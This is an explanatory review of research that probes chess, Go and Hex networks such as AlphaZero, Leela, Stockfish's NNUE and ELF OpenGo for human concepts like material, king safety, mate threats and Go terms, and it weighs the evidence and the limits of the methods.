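# Human-interpretable concepts inside chess and Go value networks

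## How a chess or Go network judges a position, and how concepts are looked for inside it

Programs that play chess or Go choose their moves by search and evaluation. Search tries out sequences of moves, and evaluation assigns a number to each position the search reaches. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, explains that a program needs both because no computer can search to the end of the game from most positions, so it has to stop and judge positions that are still undecided. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, using concepts that players already had, such as material (the pieces each side has left), king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The strongest programs now use neural networks instead, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. Such a network takes in a position and outputs an estimate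 of the game's result, with no explanation.

Since 2021, researchers have searched these networks for the concepts that human players use. Chess and Go suit this work because researchers know exactly what quantity the network learned to predict, and can check any interpretation of its internals against that quantity.

### The hand-written evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess engine, and its version 8, from 2016, is the standard example of the older method. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its evaluation as a weighted sum. The program computes a list of features of the position, multiplies each by a weight that the developers tuned partly by hand and partly automatically, and adds up the products. A toy version with invented weights, in units of one pawn and seen from White's side, might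 look like this:

| Feature (White minus Black) | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | +1 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Both bishops still on the board | +1 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Squares the pieces can reach | −6 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Pawns sheltering the king | −2 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | +0.60 |

White is better by about half a pawn, and the reason is easy to see. The extra pawn and the bishops outweigh an exposed king and cramped pieces. The real Stockfish 8 has many more features, with separate material values for the middlegame and the endgame. Its sum is reliable only in quiet positions. The material count is badly off halfway through an exchange of queens, so Stockfish plays out pending captures in a small extra search before evaluating.

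### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in 2017, has no such list. Silver and colleagues gave it only the rules of the game. In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, it lost no games while searching about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Because AlphaZero searches so few positions, it depends heavily on judging each one well.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess network layer by layer. Its input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. Twelve grids mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, and two more record repetitions of the position. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Another seven grids hold the side to move, castling rights and move counters.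 No grid records who is ahead in material or whose king is in danger.

Twenty layers then transform this input. Each produces 256 numbers per square (16,384 in all), called its activations. A layer copies the previous layer's activations, adds a correction computed from each square's near neighbours, and sets any negative result to zero. Because each correction uses only nearby squares, information about a bishop at one end of a long diagonal takes several layers to reach the other end.

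The last layer feeds two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move. The value head gives one number, v, between −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) and +1 (a certain win), with a draw at 0.

When AlphaZero plays, a search uses both heads. The procedure is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions one at a time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, write out the rule for the closely related engine Leela Chess Zero. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move a that maximises

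Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions searched below the move, P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(a) is its visit count so far, and c sets how much the search explores. The search visits a move with high P(a) early, but keeps returning to it only if the values found below it are good. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once and passes the value back up the path, flipping the sign at each turn because one side's gain is the other's loss. Checkmates and draws by rule get their exact score without the network. In training, AlphaZero repeats this process 800 times per move and tends to play the moves with the most visits.

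Training starts from random numbers. The program plays games against itself, 44 million of them in the original chess run, and each position from those games supplies two training targets. The target for the value head is the final result z of that game: −1, 0 or +1. The policy head has a different one, the proportions π in which the search divided its visits among the moves. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this loss small:

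loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes errors in the predicted result, the second penalizes move probabilities p that differ from the search's choices, and the third, scaled by a small constant c, penalizes large parameters. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Because the value head is trained to minimise squared error, it learns the expected result of games between copies of itself, mistakes included. Suppose self-play reaches much the same position a hundred times, and the side to move wins 50 games, draws 40 and loses 10. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average result, 0.4, even though under perfect play a chess position can only be a win, a draw or a loss. Some of the mistakes come from randomness added deliberately. In the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program drew its first thirty half-moves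 at random in proportion to the search's preferences, and it mixed noise into the policy head's probabilities so that games would vary. If a position is a draw with best defence but the defender usually goes wrong in self-play, a negative value for the defender is correct for this training target.

McGrath and colleagues also report that the program played 20% of its training games to the end. In the other 80%, a side resigned if its expected score fell to 5% or less (a v of about −0.9, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½). So in up to 80% of the games, the program's own estimate could decide the result it learned from. Resigning only saves time when the estimate is right, but when it is wrong, as in a position that looks hopeless but can be held, the program records a loss that was never played out. Only the games it plays to the end can correct that error.

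### Leela, KataGo and Stockfish's small network

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so most outside research uses successors.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero by volunteers, keeps the search and the self-play but now uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The network processes the 64 squares, each with its own list of numbers, as a language model processes a sequence of word fragments. In every layer, each square gathers information from all the others at once, so information no longer has to travel along a bishop's diagonal step by step. An added component uses the whole position to adjust how much each square draws on each of the others, for instance by giving king moves more weight late in the game. Monroe and colleagues measured a gain of more than 100 Elo points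 (the rating scale on which the best humans stand near 3000) over a network of the older type and similar size.

This layout is useful for research on concepts because each activation is tied to a particular square. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) could therefore examine a 15-layer Leela network's activations at a single square. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a larger released version, which also has 15 layers, with 1,024 numbers per square.

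Leela's value head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the search uses the win probability minus the loss probability. AlphaZero outputs a single number, which is 0 both for a certain draw and for a sharp position that either side is equally likely to win. Leela's three probabilities differ between these two cases. A third head predicts how many moves remain in the game.

The network is strong without any search. Monroe and colleagues' largest network reached a rating of 2374 by playing the move its policy head considered most probable, and 2466 by looking one move ahead and playing the move that led to the best value head output. The chess understanding that produces moves at that level must be in the network's parameters, which is why researchers study the network apart from the search.

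KataGo is the corresponding open-source program for Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid and score the points they occupy or surround. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) set out to match AlphaZero's results with a fraction of the computation. One obstacle he identified is that hundreds of moves yield a single win or loss, which doesn't indicate which part of the board the network misjudged. Wu therefore added heads that predict the final score difference and which player will own each point of the board, so that misjudging a corner produces an error in that corner. These predictions sped up learning even in networks that had reached about professional strength. But because Wu wrote territory, a human concept, into the training target, finding it inside KataGo is not evidence that self-play discovers it unaided, which makes KataGo a less clean test case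 than AlphaZero.

Stockfish kept its fast search but replaced its hand-written evaluation with a very small network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", a design that Yu Nasu invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes the first version, which arrived with Stockfish 12. It had four shallow layers, and its inputs recorded where each piece stood relative to a king. It was trained to match the old hand-written evaluation after a moderately deep search, so in this version human chess knowledge still reached the network through these training targets.

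The Stockfish team has since removed the hand-written evaluation altogether, in version 16.1. The announcement of Stockfish 18 mentions training on more than 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. For version 19, the latest release as of late 2026, the team rescored all of its hundreds of billions of training positions with a Leela network. Much of what Stockfish now predicts is therefore Leela's estimate of the result. The developers have also brought human concepts back through the network's inputs, adding inputs in version 18 that mark which pieces are under threat and inputs in version 19 for pairs of pawns.

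### Concepts and linear probes

Researchers must turn a human notion into something a computer can calculate before they can look for it in any of these networks. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. "Has both bishops" is either 1 or 0, material balance is measured in pawns, and a mobility score can take any value.

The old Stockfish provides many ready-made concepts. Its evaluation has parts for material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, and the program reports each one separately along with the total. McGrath and colleagues used these terms from Stockfish 8 as labels for the corresponding human concepts, choosing that version because an earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games refers to it. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as pins, forks and details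 of pawn structure. The labels are only approximations of human concepts, since "king safety" here, for example, is one team's formula and does not exactly match any grandmaster's judgement.

The search itself uses a linear probe. Take a large set of positions, run each through the network, and write down the activations z of one layer together with the true value c of the concept. Then fit a weighted sum of the activations, w·z + b, that comes as close as possible to c. With N positions, the weights are those that minimise

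(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to λ times the total size of the probe's weights. The researchers choose λ by testing on separate positions. A weight goes to zero if it reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, a function maps the probe's weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe for a numerical concept on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

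The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful one, such as a second neural network, could compute king safety from the piece locations, and its success would then show nothing about how the chess network arranges information. But the sparsity penalty can make the probe miss a concept that a layer represents perfectly well. Suppose a layer marks a capturable queen by a high activation on the queen's own square. A complete probe would need weight on all 64 squares, but the penalty discourages that, so the probe may cover only the squares where queens are most often captured and therefore score poorly.

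The usual score for a numerical concept is r squared:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − prediction)² / Σ (c − average of c)²

r² is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average. If three positions have true values 0, 2 and 4 and a probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, its squared errors sum to 2, guessing the average gives 8, and r² is 0.75. Perfect prediction gives 1, and a probe no better than the average gives 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept and rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.8.

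A high probe score means little without a comparison, and McGrath and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input. The number of knights White has is a sum over one input grid, so a probe can find it there, and finding it again in layer ten doesn't show that the network learned it. If the probe reads a concept well from layer ten but badly from the input, the layers in between have put it into a more readable form. The second control replaced the concept with random numbers. Nothing can predict fresh random numbers for positions outside the training set, so a score above zero would expose a fault, such as the same positions appearing in both training and test sets. This control is weaker, because a network that had learned nothing would also pass it. Comparison with the network at the very start of training is more informative, because even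 untrained layers give the probe more than twice as many numbers as the input contains.

### Why a readable concept may be neither new nor in use

A concept in this sense is a function of the position, and the network receives the whole position as input, so everything needed to calculate king safety is present before the first layer. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that later layers can lose information about the position but never add any. They can, however, make the information more accessible. McGrath and colleagues compare an image with an encrypted copy of it, which has the same content but is useless to a person looking at it. A rising r² from layer to layer means that the concept is becoming more accessible to a simple weighted sum.

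The score also doesn't show which quantity the probe has detected. In human games, the side with more material often has greater mobility too, so a probe for mobility could get part of its score by detecting material. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the same correlation holds there.

A probe can find a concept in the network's activations without showing that the concept affects the output. The researcher adds the probe, and the value head may give no weight to the activations it reads. Testing for an effect requires an intervention. The obvious one is to change the concept on the board and see whether the evaluation changes, but the rules of chess can make it hard to change one concept alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its king and open to capture. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so at least two concepts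 change at once. The alternative is to alter the activations directly. This tests whether the network relies on them, but it risks putting the network in a state that no real position would produce, where its output may be meaningless.

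## The case that self-taught chess networks share human concepts

Image classifiers and language models contain many human concepts, but these may have come from their training data, all of which people wrote or selected. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so any human concepts it contains could not have come from human data. For this reason, Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, calls AlphaZero an ideal independent test.

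McGrath and colleagues, who include the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether human concepts appear in the self-taught network AlphaZero. They reasoned that if the concepts appear even there, they will probably appear in other strong networks too. If they do not, explaining AlphaZero's judgements in human terms would be a rationalisation unrelated to what the network computes.

In its strongest form, the view that their results support is that material, threats and king safety are facts about the game that help to predict who wins, not just conventions among chess players. Anything that learns to predict results well will therefore come to compute them, even without a teacher. A sentence such as "White is worse because his king is exposed" can then describe a real step in the network's computation. The chess publisher ChessBase, whose archive supplied the human games for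 the study, presented the findings in 2021 as a sign that AlphaZero may have more in common with human players than most people believe. McGrath and colleagues are more cautious in the 2022 journal version, where they call their results far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero and write that they can reconstruct many human concepts from its activations "at least in part".

### Probing every layer throughout training

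The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase's archive and computed concept values and AlphaZero's activations for every position. They then removed duplicates and sampled positions for their probes. The labels were 93 quantities from Stockfish 8, mostly the same dozen terms split by side and game phase, and 116 concepts the researchers wrote themselves.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each concept at the input and at each of the twenty layers. They repeated this on copies of the network saved at many points during a million training steps. Each step adjusts the network's parameters using a batch of 4,096 positions, and every 1,000 steps the newest network replaces the one used for self-play. The probe scores for each concept form a grid, which they call a what-when-where plot, with layers along one axis and training steps along the other. The scores at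 layer 0 and step 0 provide the comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network.

The positions stay the same throughout, so a change in the score can only come from a change in the network. However, the scores describe AlphaZero on positions that people reach, which may differ from those it reaches in its own games.

The grid for Stockfish's total score is the most striking. Early in training, the probe can hardly predict the score. R squared starts to climb after 16,000 steps, exceeds 0.75 after ten layers by 64,000 steps, and levels off at about 128,000 steps. A weighted sum of one layer's activations can therefore account for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's score, which played no part in AlphaZero's training.

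Scores for many other concepts also stay low until about 32,000 steps and then rise quickly. AlphaZero's opening play changes in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head spreads its probability almost evenly over all first moves. Then, within about 10,000 steps, it adopts the advance of the king's pawn as a sensible first move. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the share it gives to four standard replies to that advance grows from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network has to learn about material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not establish that one depends on the other. When the scores rise also depends on the training settings, and the researchers expect that the timing would change if new networks took over the self-play more or less often.

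To check that this was not an accident of one run, the researchers retrained AlphaZero with different random seeds and repeated all the probes. The new grids closely resembled the first set, but move preferences varied much more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider equally good. Of four training runs, two gave about 90% of the probability to one reply and two gave nearly as much to the other. One would expect this pattern if the concepts belong to the game and the preference between equal moves is a matter of chance.

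However, AlphaZero's choice of first move developed differently from that of human players. Almost all recorded games before 1800 opened with the king's pawn, and later players gradually added alternatives. AlphaZero began training with every first move equally likely and then narrowed its choice.

### From piece counts to mate threats

The other axis of the grid roughly shows where in the network each concept forms. Whether the side to move is in check, or can capture the opponent's queen, becomes steadily more readable over the first several layers. This fits the network's design, because information about distant pieces needs several layers to reach a given square.

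A probe can read each side's piece total at every layer, including the input, and even in the untrained network. The difference between the two totals becomes readable only with training, and is easier to read in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network computes even this simple concept and stores the result compactly, because their sparse probe cannot use the whole board to do the subtraction itself.

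The mate threat is the most demanding concept that the probes detect well. A position contains a mate threat if the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the side to move passed. To detect it, the network must work out a move that the opponent is not yet allowed to make, and whether the king could escape. The probe's accuracy rises all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's network computes at least one move ahead, before any search begins.

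The researchers also looked for structure without supplying labels. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to compress each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, which they then displayed on the board. One pattern in layer 3 is stronger on squares that more of the opponent's pieces can move to. Other patterns show the diagonal moves available to each side, reaching further from layer to layer. Nobody chose these patterns for matching a human concept, so they add some independent support. But most of the patterns in later layers have no explanation so far.

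### Concepts that fade and concepts that never appear

For most concepts, the score stops rising at about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the second half of the network may be selecting moves or computing something not on their list of concepts. Probes for human concepts cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes studying machines through human concepts as a bias that limits what researchers can discover.

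A few concepts become much harder to read in later layers. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and imbalance peak early and then drop sharply. (Imbalance is the Stockfish term that compares the types of pieces on each side, for example by rewarding a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight.) McGrath and colleagues give two explanations.

A probe may fail to detect a concept in a later layer because the network has already used the information and discarded it. Suppose an early layer records that a knight attacks the queen and that the queen can escape with check. A later layer could keep only the conclusion that no material is lost, and a probe for the attack would then fail at that layer.

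The other possibility is that the information remains in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. For example, a later layer might represent a threat with a positive number when the king is safe and a negative number when the king is exposed. Over many positions the two cancel, so a linear probe scores close to zero even though the layer records every threat.

On either account, the concept is an intermediate result. Human explanations could still be faithful, because "Black stands worse since his queen is under attack" may correctly describe a step toward the evaluation. But anyone who examined only the last layer would miss the concept. Linear probes alone cannot show which account is correct.

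The probe score for Stockfish's threats term first rises and then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger during training. Stockfish calculates this term from both which threats exist and how much each one is worth. Probes identify specific threats well, such as a possible queen capture, so the network evidently detects threats. It may have learned to assign them different values than Stockfish does.

The probes never recovered some concepts, most of which involve pawns. One is the number of a player's own pawns on squares of the same colour as his bishop. Players with one bishop learn early to watch this number because those pawns block the bishop. The probe for it did poorly at every layer and every stage of training, and the probes for a few other concepts scored near zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty is the cause, since there are usually more pawns on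 the board than other pieces and the probe needs more weights to cover them. That is plausible, but the case for shared concepts is still weakest on pawn structure, which is a large part of human chess teaching.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik provided a check that didn't use probes. The researchers played saved versions of AlphaZero against each other in three pairings and gave him 100 games from each pairing. He described the differences in style before seeing any of the other results.

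| Pairing (training steps) | Result for the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version has a crude idea of material and loses pieces in complicated exchanges |
| 32,000 against 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The earlier version misjudges king safety, underestimating its opponent's attacks and overestimating its own |
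| 64,000 against 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version knows better which attacks will work, so it can accept a sacrifice, defend and win |

(The published results for the last pairing add up to 80 games.)

His order agrees with the probes and with a separate analysis in which McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from the Stockfish terms: material comes first, and king safety gains importance from about 32,000 steps. He worked from the games alone, so the agreement suggests that these concepts affect play and are not just readable in the activations. But the agreement is loose. It comes from one expert, who also co-wrote the paper, and nobody defined in advance what would have counted as a mismatch. People also learn about material before king safety, so a grandmaster might expect to find that order.

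Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill, the calculation of short forcing sequences, before positional skill. To test this, McGrath and colleagues used ten openings he chose that lead to sharp play and ten that lead to quiet play. Each pair of saved versions played 1,000 games from each set. If tactics come first, the later version should have a bigger advantage in the sharp openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the gain was 365 Elo points in sharp openings and 343 in quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it was 152 and 123. Both differences are consistent with Kramnik's remark, but they are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

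### Stockfish's network against its own formula

Between versions 12 and 16, Stockfish contained both its old hand-written evaluation and its new neural network. This let Pálsson and Björnsson compare the two in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). They used version 14.1, then the latest, and 100,000 positions from a data set that Leela had generated. Stockfish's first network learned from the hand-written evaluation, so agreement between the two is less surprising than it would be in AlphaZero, and disagreement is more surprising.

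Their first method used only the network's output. They fitted a weighted sum of the thirteen hand-written terms to the network's evaluation and found that it explained less than 50% of the variation (an r squared below 0.5). To see which terms mattered most, they computed Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among the terms. A term's Shapley value is the average amount that adding it to the prediction raises r squared, taken over the different orders in which the terms could be added.

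| Term | Share of the hand-written evaluation | Share of the network's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Six other terms together | 0.026 | 0.009 |

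The shares should add up to the r squared of the full prediction. They add up to 1 for the hand-written evaluation, because it is the sum of these terms. For the network they add up to about 0.75, which conflicts with the figure of less than 50%. Pálsson and Björnsson do not explain the difference, so the ranking of the terms is safer to rely on than the sizes of their shares.

The table also shows that material accounts for more than half of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 14.1. If the same is true of version 8, a probe could achieve much of AlphaZero's r squared of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score by detecting little more than which side has more pieces.

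Pálsson and Björnsson then probed the network using ridge regression, which keeps weights small by penalising their squares but, unlike the sparse probes used on AlphaZero, does not force most of them to zero. They probed only the input and the first hidden layer, because the network then splits into eight branches and uses one depending on the number of pieces left. Every concept was easier to read from the first hidden layer than from the input. The score for the winnable term more than quadrupled, while the score for the space term, one of the least important for the evaluation, hardly rose. The first layer thus made the biggest difference to the concepts most useful for the evaluation, as the shared-concepts view predicts.

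King safety is the exception. The hand-written version considers weak squares, the pawns around the king and the attacking pieces, but it contributes little to the network's evaluation, and probes detect it poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore inspected positions by hand in which the hand-written and network evaluations clearly favored opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluation was more realistic about whether the attack would succeed. They conclude that the network does assess king safety, by a better method than the programmers' formula. If so, a low probe score can mean that the network represents a human concept in a way that differs from one team's definition of it. This interpretation of the examples is reasonable, but it makes the shared-concepts view harder to refute, because almost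 any low score could be explained the same way.

The network was also better at detecting forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, all of which the old Stockfish could find only by searching. McGrath and colleagues had attributed similar abilities in AlphaZero to the policy head, whose training target rewards predicting the consequences of moves. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn to detect such threats from evaluation alone.

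### Which limits later work has addressed

McGrath and colleagues list several weaknesses of their method, and work from 2025 and 2026 has dealt with some of them.

The Stockfish 8 terms used as concept labels are partly matters of opinion. Sandmann and colleagues, who applied them to a Leela network, also found that many are zero whenever the relevant pieces are missing, and that the endgame versions of the queen and space terms are zero in every position. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) avoided matters of opinion in *Playing Dumb* by using 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can settle from the board. Their probes were right about 96% of the time. But they studied Maia-2, a network that learned to predict human moves, so the result shows that clearly defined concepts can be read from a network, but not whether a self-taught network has them.

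Human experts are a difficult standard to use because they often disagree. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked fifteen titled players which of two explanations better accounted for one side's advantage. When two players judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Researchers have made the most progress on the limit posed by the sparsity penalty. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela, which did learn by self-play. They trained simplified replacements for the network's layers, each of which has to reproduce its layer's output using only a few features at a time from a large set. All 64 squares share the same set, so a capturable queen can activate the same feature on any square. This removes the problem of a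 sparse probe that covers only the most likely squares.

Lin and colleagues interpreted the features after the method had found them, without specifying in advance which concepts to look for. They then tested each interpretation against a rule stated in chess terms. Precision is the share of a feature's activations in which the rule holds, and recall is the share of the cases covered by the rule in which the feature is active. A feature for enemy pieces that a pawn can capture had 97% precision and 87% recall. One for mate threats by the enemy queen had 67% precision and 10% recall. Lin and colleagues think recall is often low because the network makes finer distinctions than their rule, splitting one human concept among several features. They chose which features to publish, so the list shows that Leela has recognisable chess concepts but not what share of its features are recognisable.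 They report that they had trouble interpreting some features.

Confounding, where a probe detects something that merely accompanies its target concept, has proved harder to rule out. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a network that had not learned by self-play. They fitted probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so breaks up many familiar patterns. The probes lost accuracy, with the one for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) falling from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns, but the probes themselves may have relied on features that accompany outposts only in ordinary games.

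Litman separates concepts by editing the board. In a position where a knight can attack the king and queen together, he moves the enemy king to a nearby safe square, so that the same knight move attacks only the queen. A similar edit leaves only the check. Each edit isolates one part of the fork and leaves most of the position unchanged. This method suits concepts that depend on one or two pieces, but would be much harder to apply to mobility or king safety, which depend on most of the board. Litman, too, uses a network trained on human play. Lin and colleagues alter some of their features inside the network instead of editing the board.

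McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear cutoff between an r squared of 0 and one of 1 above which a concept counts as present. They suggest examining the probe's errors instead. If a probe is accurate on half the positions and badly wrong on the rest, what the failures have in common may show how the network's concept differs from the human one.

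## Human concepts in Go and Hex networks

Many of the labels in the chess studies came from programmers who had spent decades turning chess knowledge into formulas. Chess also has an obvious concept to start with, piece value, because a queen is worth more than a knight in almost any position. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on where it stands and what surrounds it. Players have a large vocabulary for these relations, but much of it has no agreed formula. If self-taught chess networks contain human concepts because those concepts help predict results, Go networks should contain human Go concepts too.

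In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, and a group with only one liberty left is in atari. An eye is an empty area enclosed by one player's stones. A group with two eyes is alive, meaning safe from capture, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once.

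### Words from Go reviews as labels

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used reviewers' comments to label positions for concepts that lack formulas. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where, until 2016, players could submit games for stronger volunteers to comment on. The 9,524 games on full-size boards have 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. For each of the 30 most frequent Go terms, they labelled a position positive if its comment contained the term. Sixty ordinary words, such as "the" and "looking", served as controls.

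The researchers also wrote rules that check the board itself for four patterns: walls (four or more stones in a row), eyes, cuts (moves that stop two enemy groups from connecting) and ladders (a type of chase across the board).

Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks, treating both as policy networks, which choose moves. One learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play, like DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The imitation network has no value head, so a concept that appears in both networks need not be related to estimating the result.

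The probes predicted whether a position's comment contained a given word, using either a layer of the network or the raw board. Their score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

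| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-taught network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that has approached a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Established local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
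| Territory | Empty space under a player's control | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | Toward the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Probes for the 30 terms scored an average of 0.68 in the imitation network and 0.70 in the self-taught one, well above the control words. Probes for the four board patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98. The patterns were easiest to detect in early layers, and the terms in middle to late layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that reviewers' language describes more abstract features than the board patterns, and that the networks compute these features in later layers.

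Much of the gap in scores between board patterns and words comes from the labels. Reviewers often mention things that never happened in the game and leave out what both players can already see. "Eye", for example, is one of the easily readable board patterns but scores only 0.67 and 0.73 as a word. A low score for "territory" or "shape" is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the concept.

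Pincers and joseki belong mostly to the opening, so a probe could score highly on these words partly by detecting a nearly empty board. That can't be the whole explanation, because a probe on the raw board can also count stones, yet most words are easier to predict from later layers. But one of the control words, "opponents", scored 0.89 in the self-taught network, higher than every Go term except "pincer". Tomlin and colleagues think it accompanies certain Go concepts. If so, a Go term could also get its score from something that merely accompanies it. The late peak may also occur because most comments are about moves, and the late layers of a policy network are close to its choice of move.

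The most useful result for the shared-concepts view is that the two networks' scores across words have a correlation of 0.97, although one network learned from other players' games and the other from its own. Some of this similarity must come from the words themselves, because a word that reviewers use inconsistently is hard to predict from any network. Still, the network that never saw a human game did slightly better on most terms, so self-play evidently doesn't make human terms harder to find in the way a network organises the board.

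### Encoding a concept and playing by it in Hex

Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that the networks use what the probes find. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues paired probes with tests of play in Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Stones never leave the board, and a draw is impossible. Players have catalogued many useful patterns exactly, which makes Hex easier to label than Go.

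The simplest pattern is the bridge, in which two stones of one colour have two empty cells between them that each touch both stones. If the opponent takes one cell, the owner takes the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Lovering and colleagues tested seven helpful patterns like this, including larger versions of the bridge, connections to the edge and two kinds of ladder. They also tested two patterns that show where not to play. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, because that player can respond to any opposing stone placed there by making it useless.

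Lovering and colleagues took the network from a set of AlphaZero-style programs that Andy Jones had already trained on a 9 by 9 board. For each pattern, they generated about 2,500 boards, some containing the pattern and others containing the same stones moved to random cells. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the geometry of Hex. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the rearranged ones.

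To test whether the program also uses a pattern when it plays, the researchers built boards where the outcome depends on that pattern. In the bridge test, both players' chains are nearly complete, the opponent intrudes into the bridge, and the program must reply in the other cell or lose. In the tests for dead and captured cells, the program passes the test if it never fills the useless cell during the rest of the game.

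By the end of training, the program could win with all seven helpful patterns, and the probes detected them, mostly with high selectivity. Selectivity was lower for the two ladder patterns, which were easy to detect even on the rearranged boards, perhaps because they lie along the edge and can appear in fewer places. The program's play began to improve about halfway through training, and the full program with search passed the tests before the policy head did on its own. Play also improved before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues infer that search discovers a pattern by trying out moves, and that the network then learns it as the policy head is trained to match the search.

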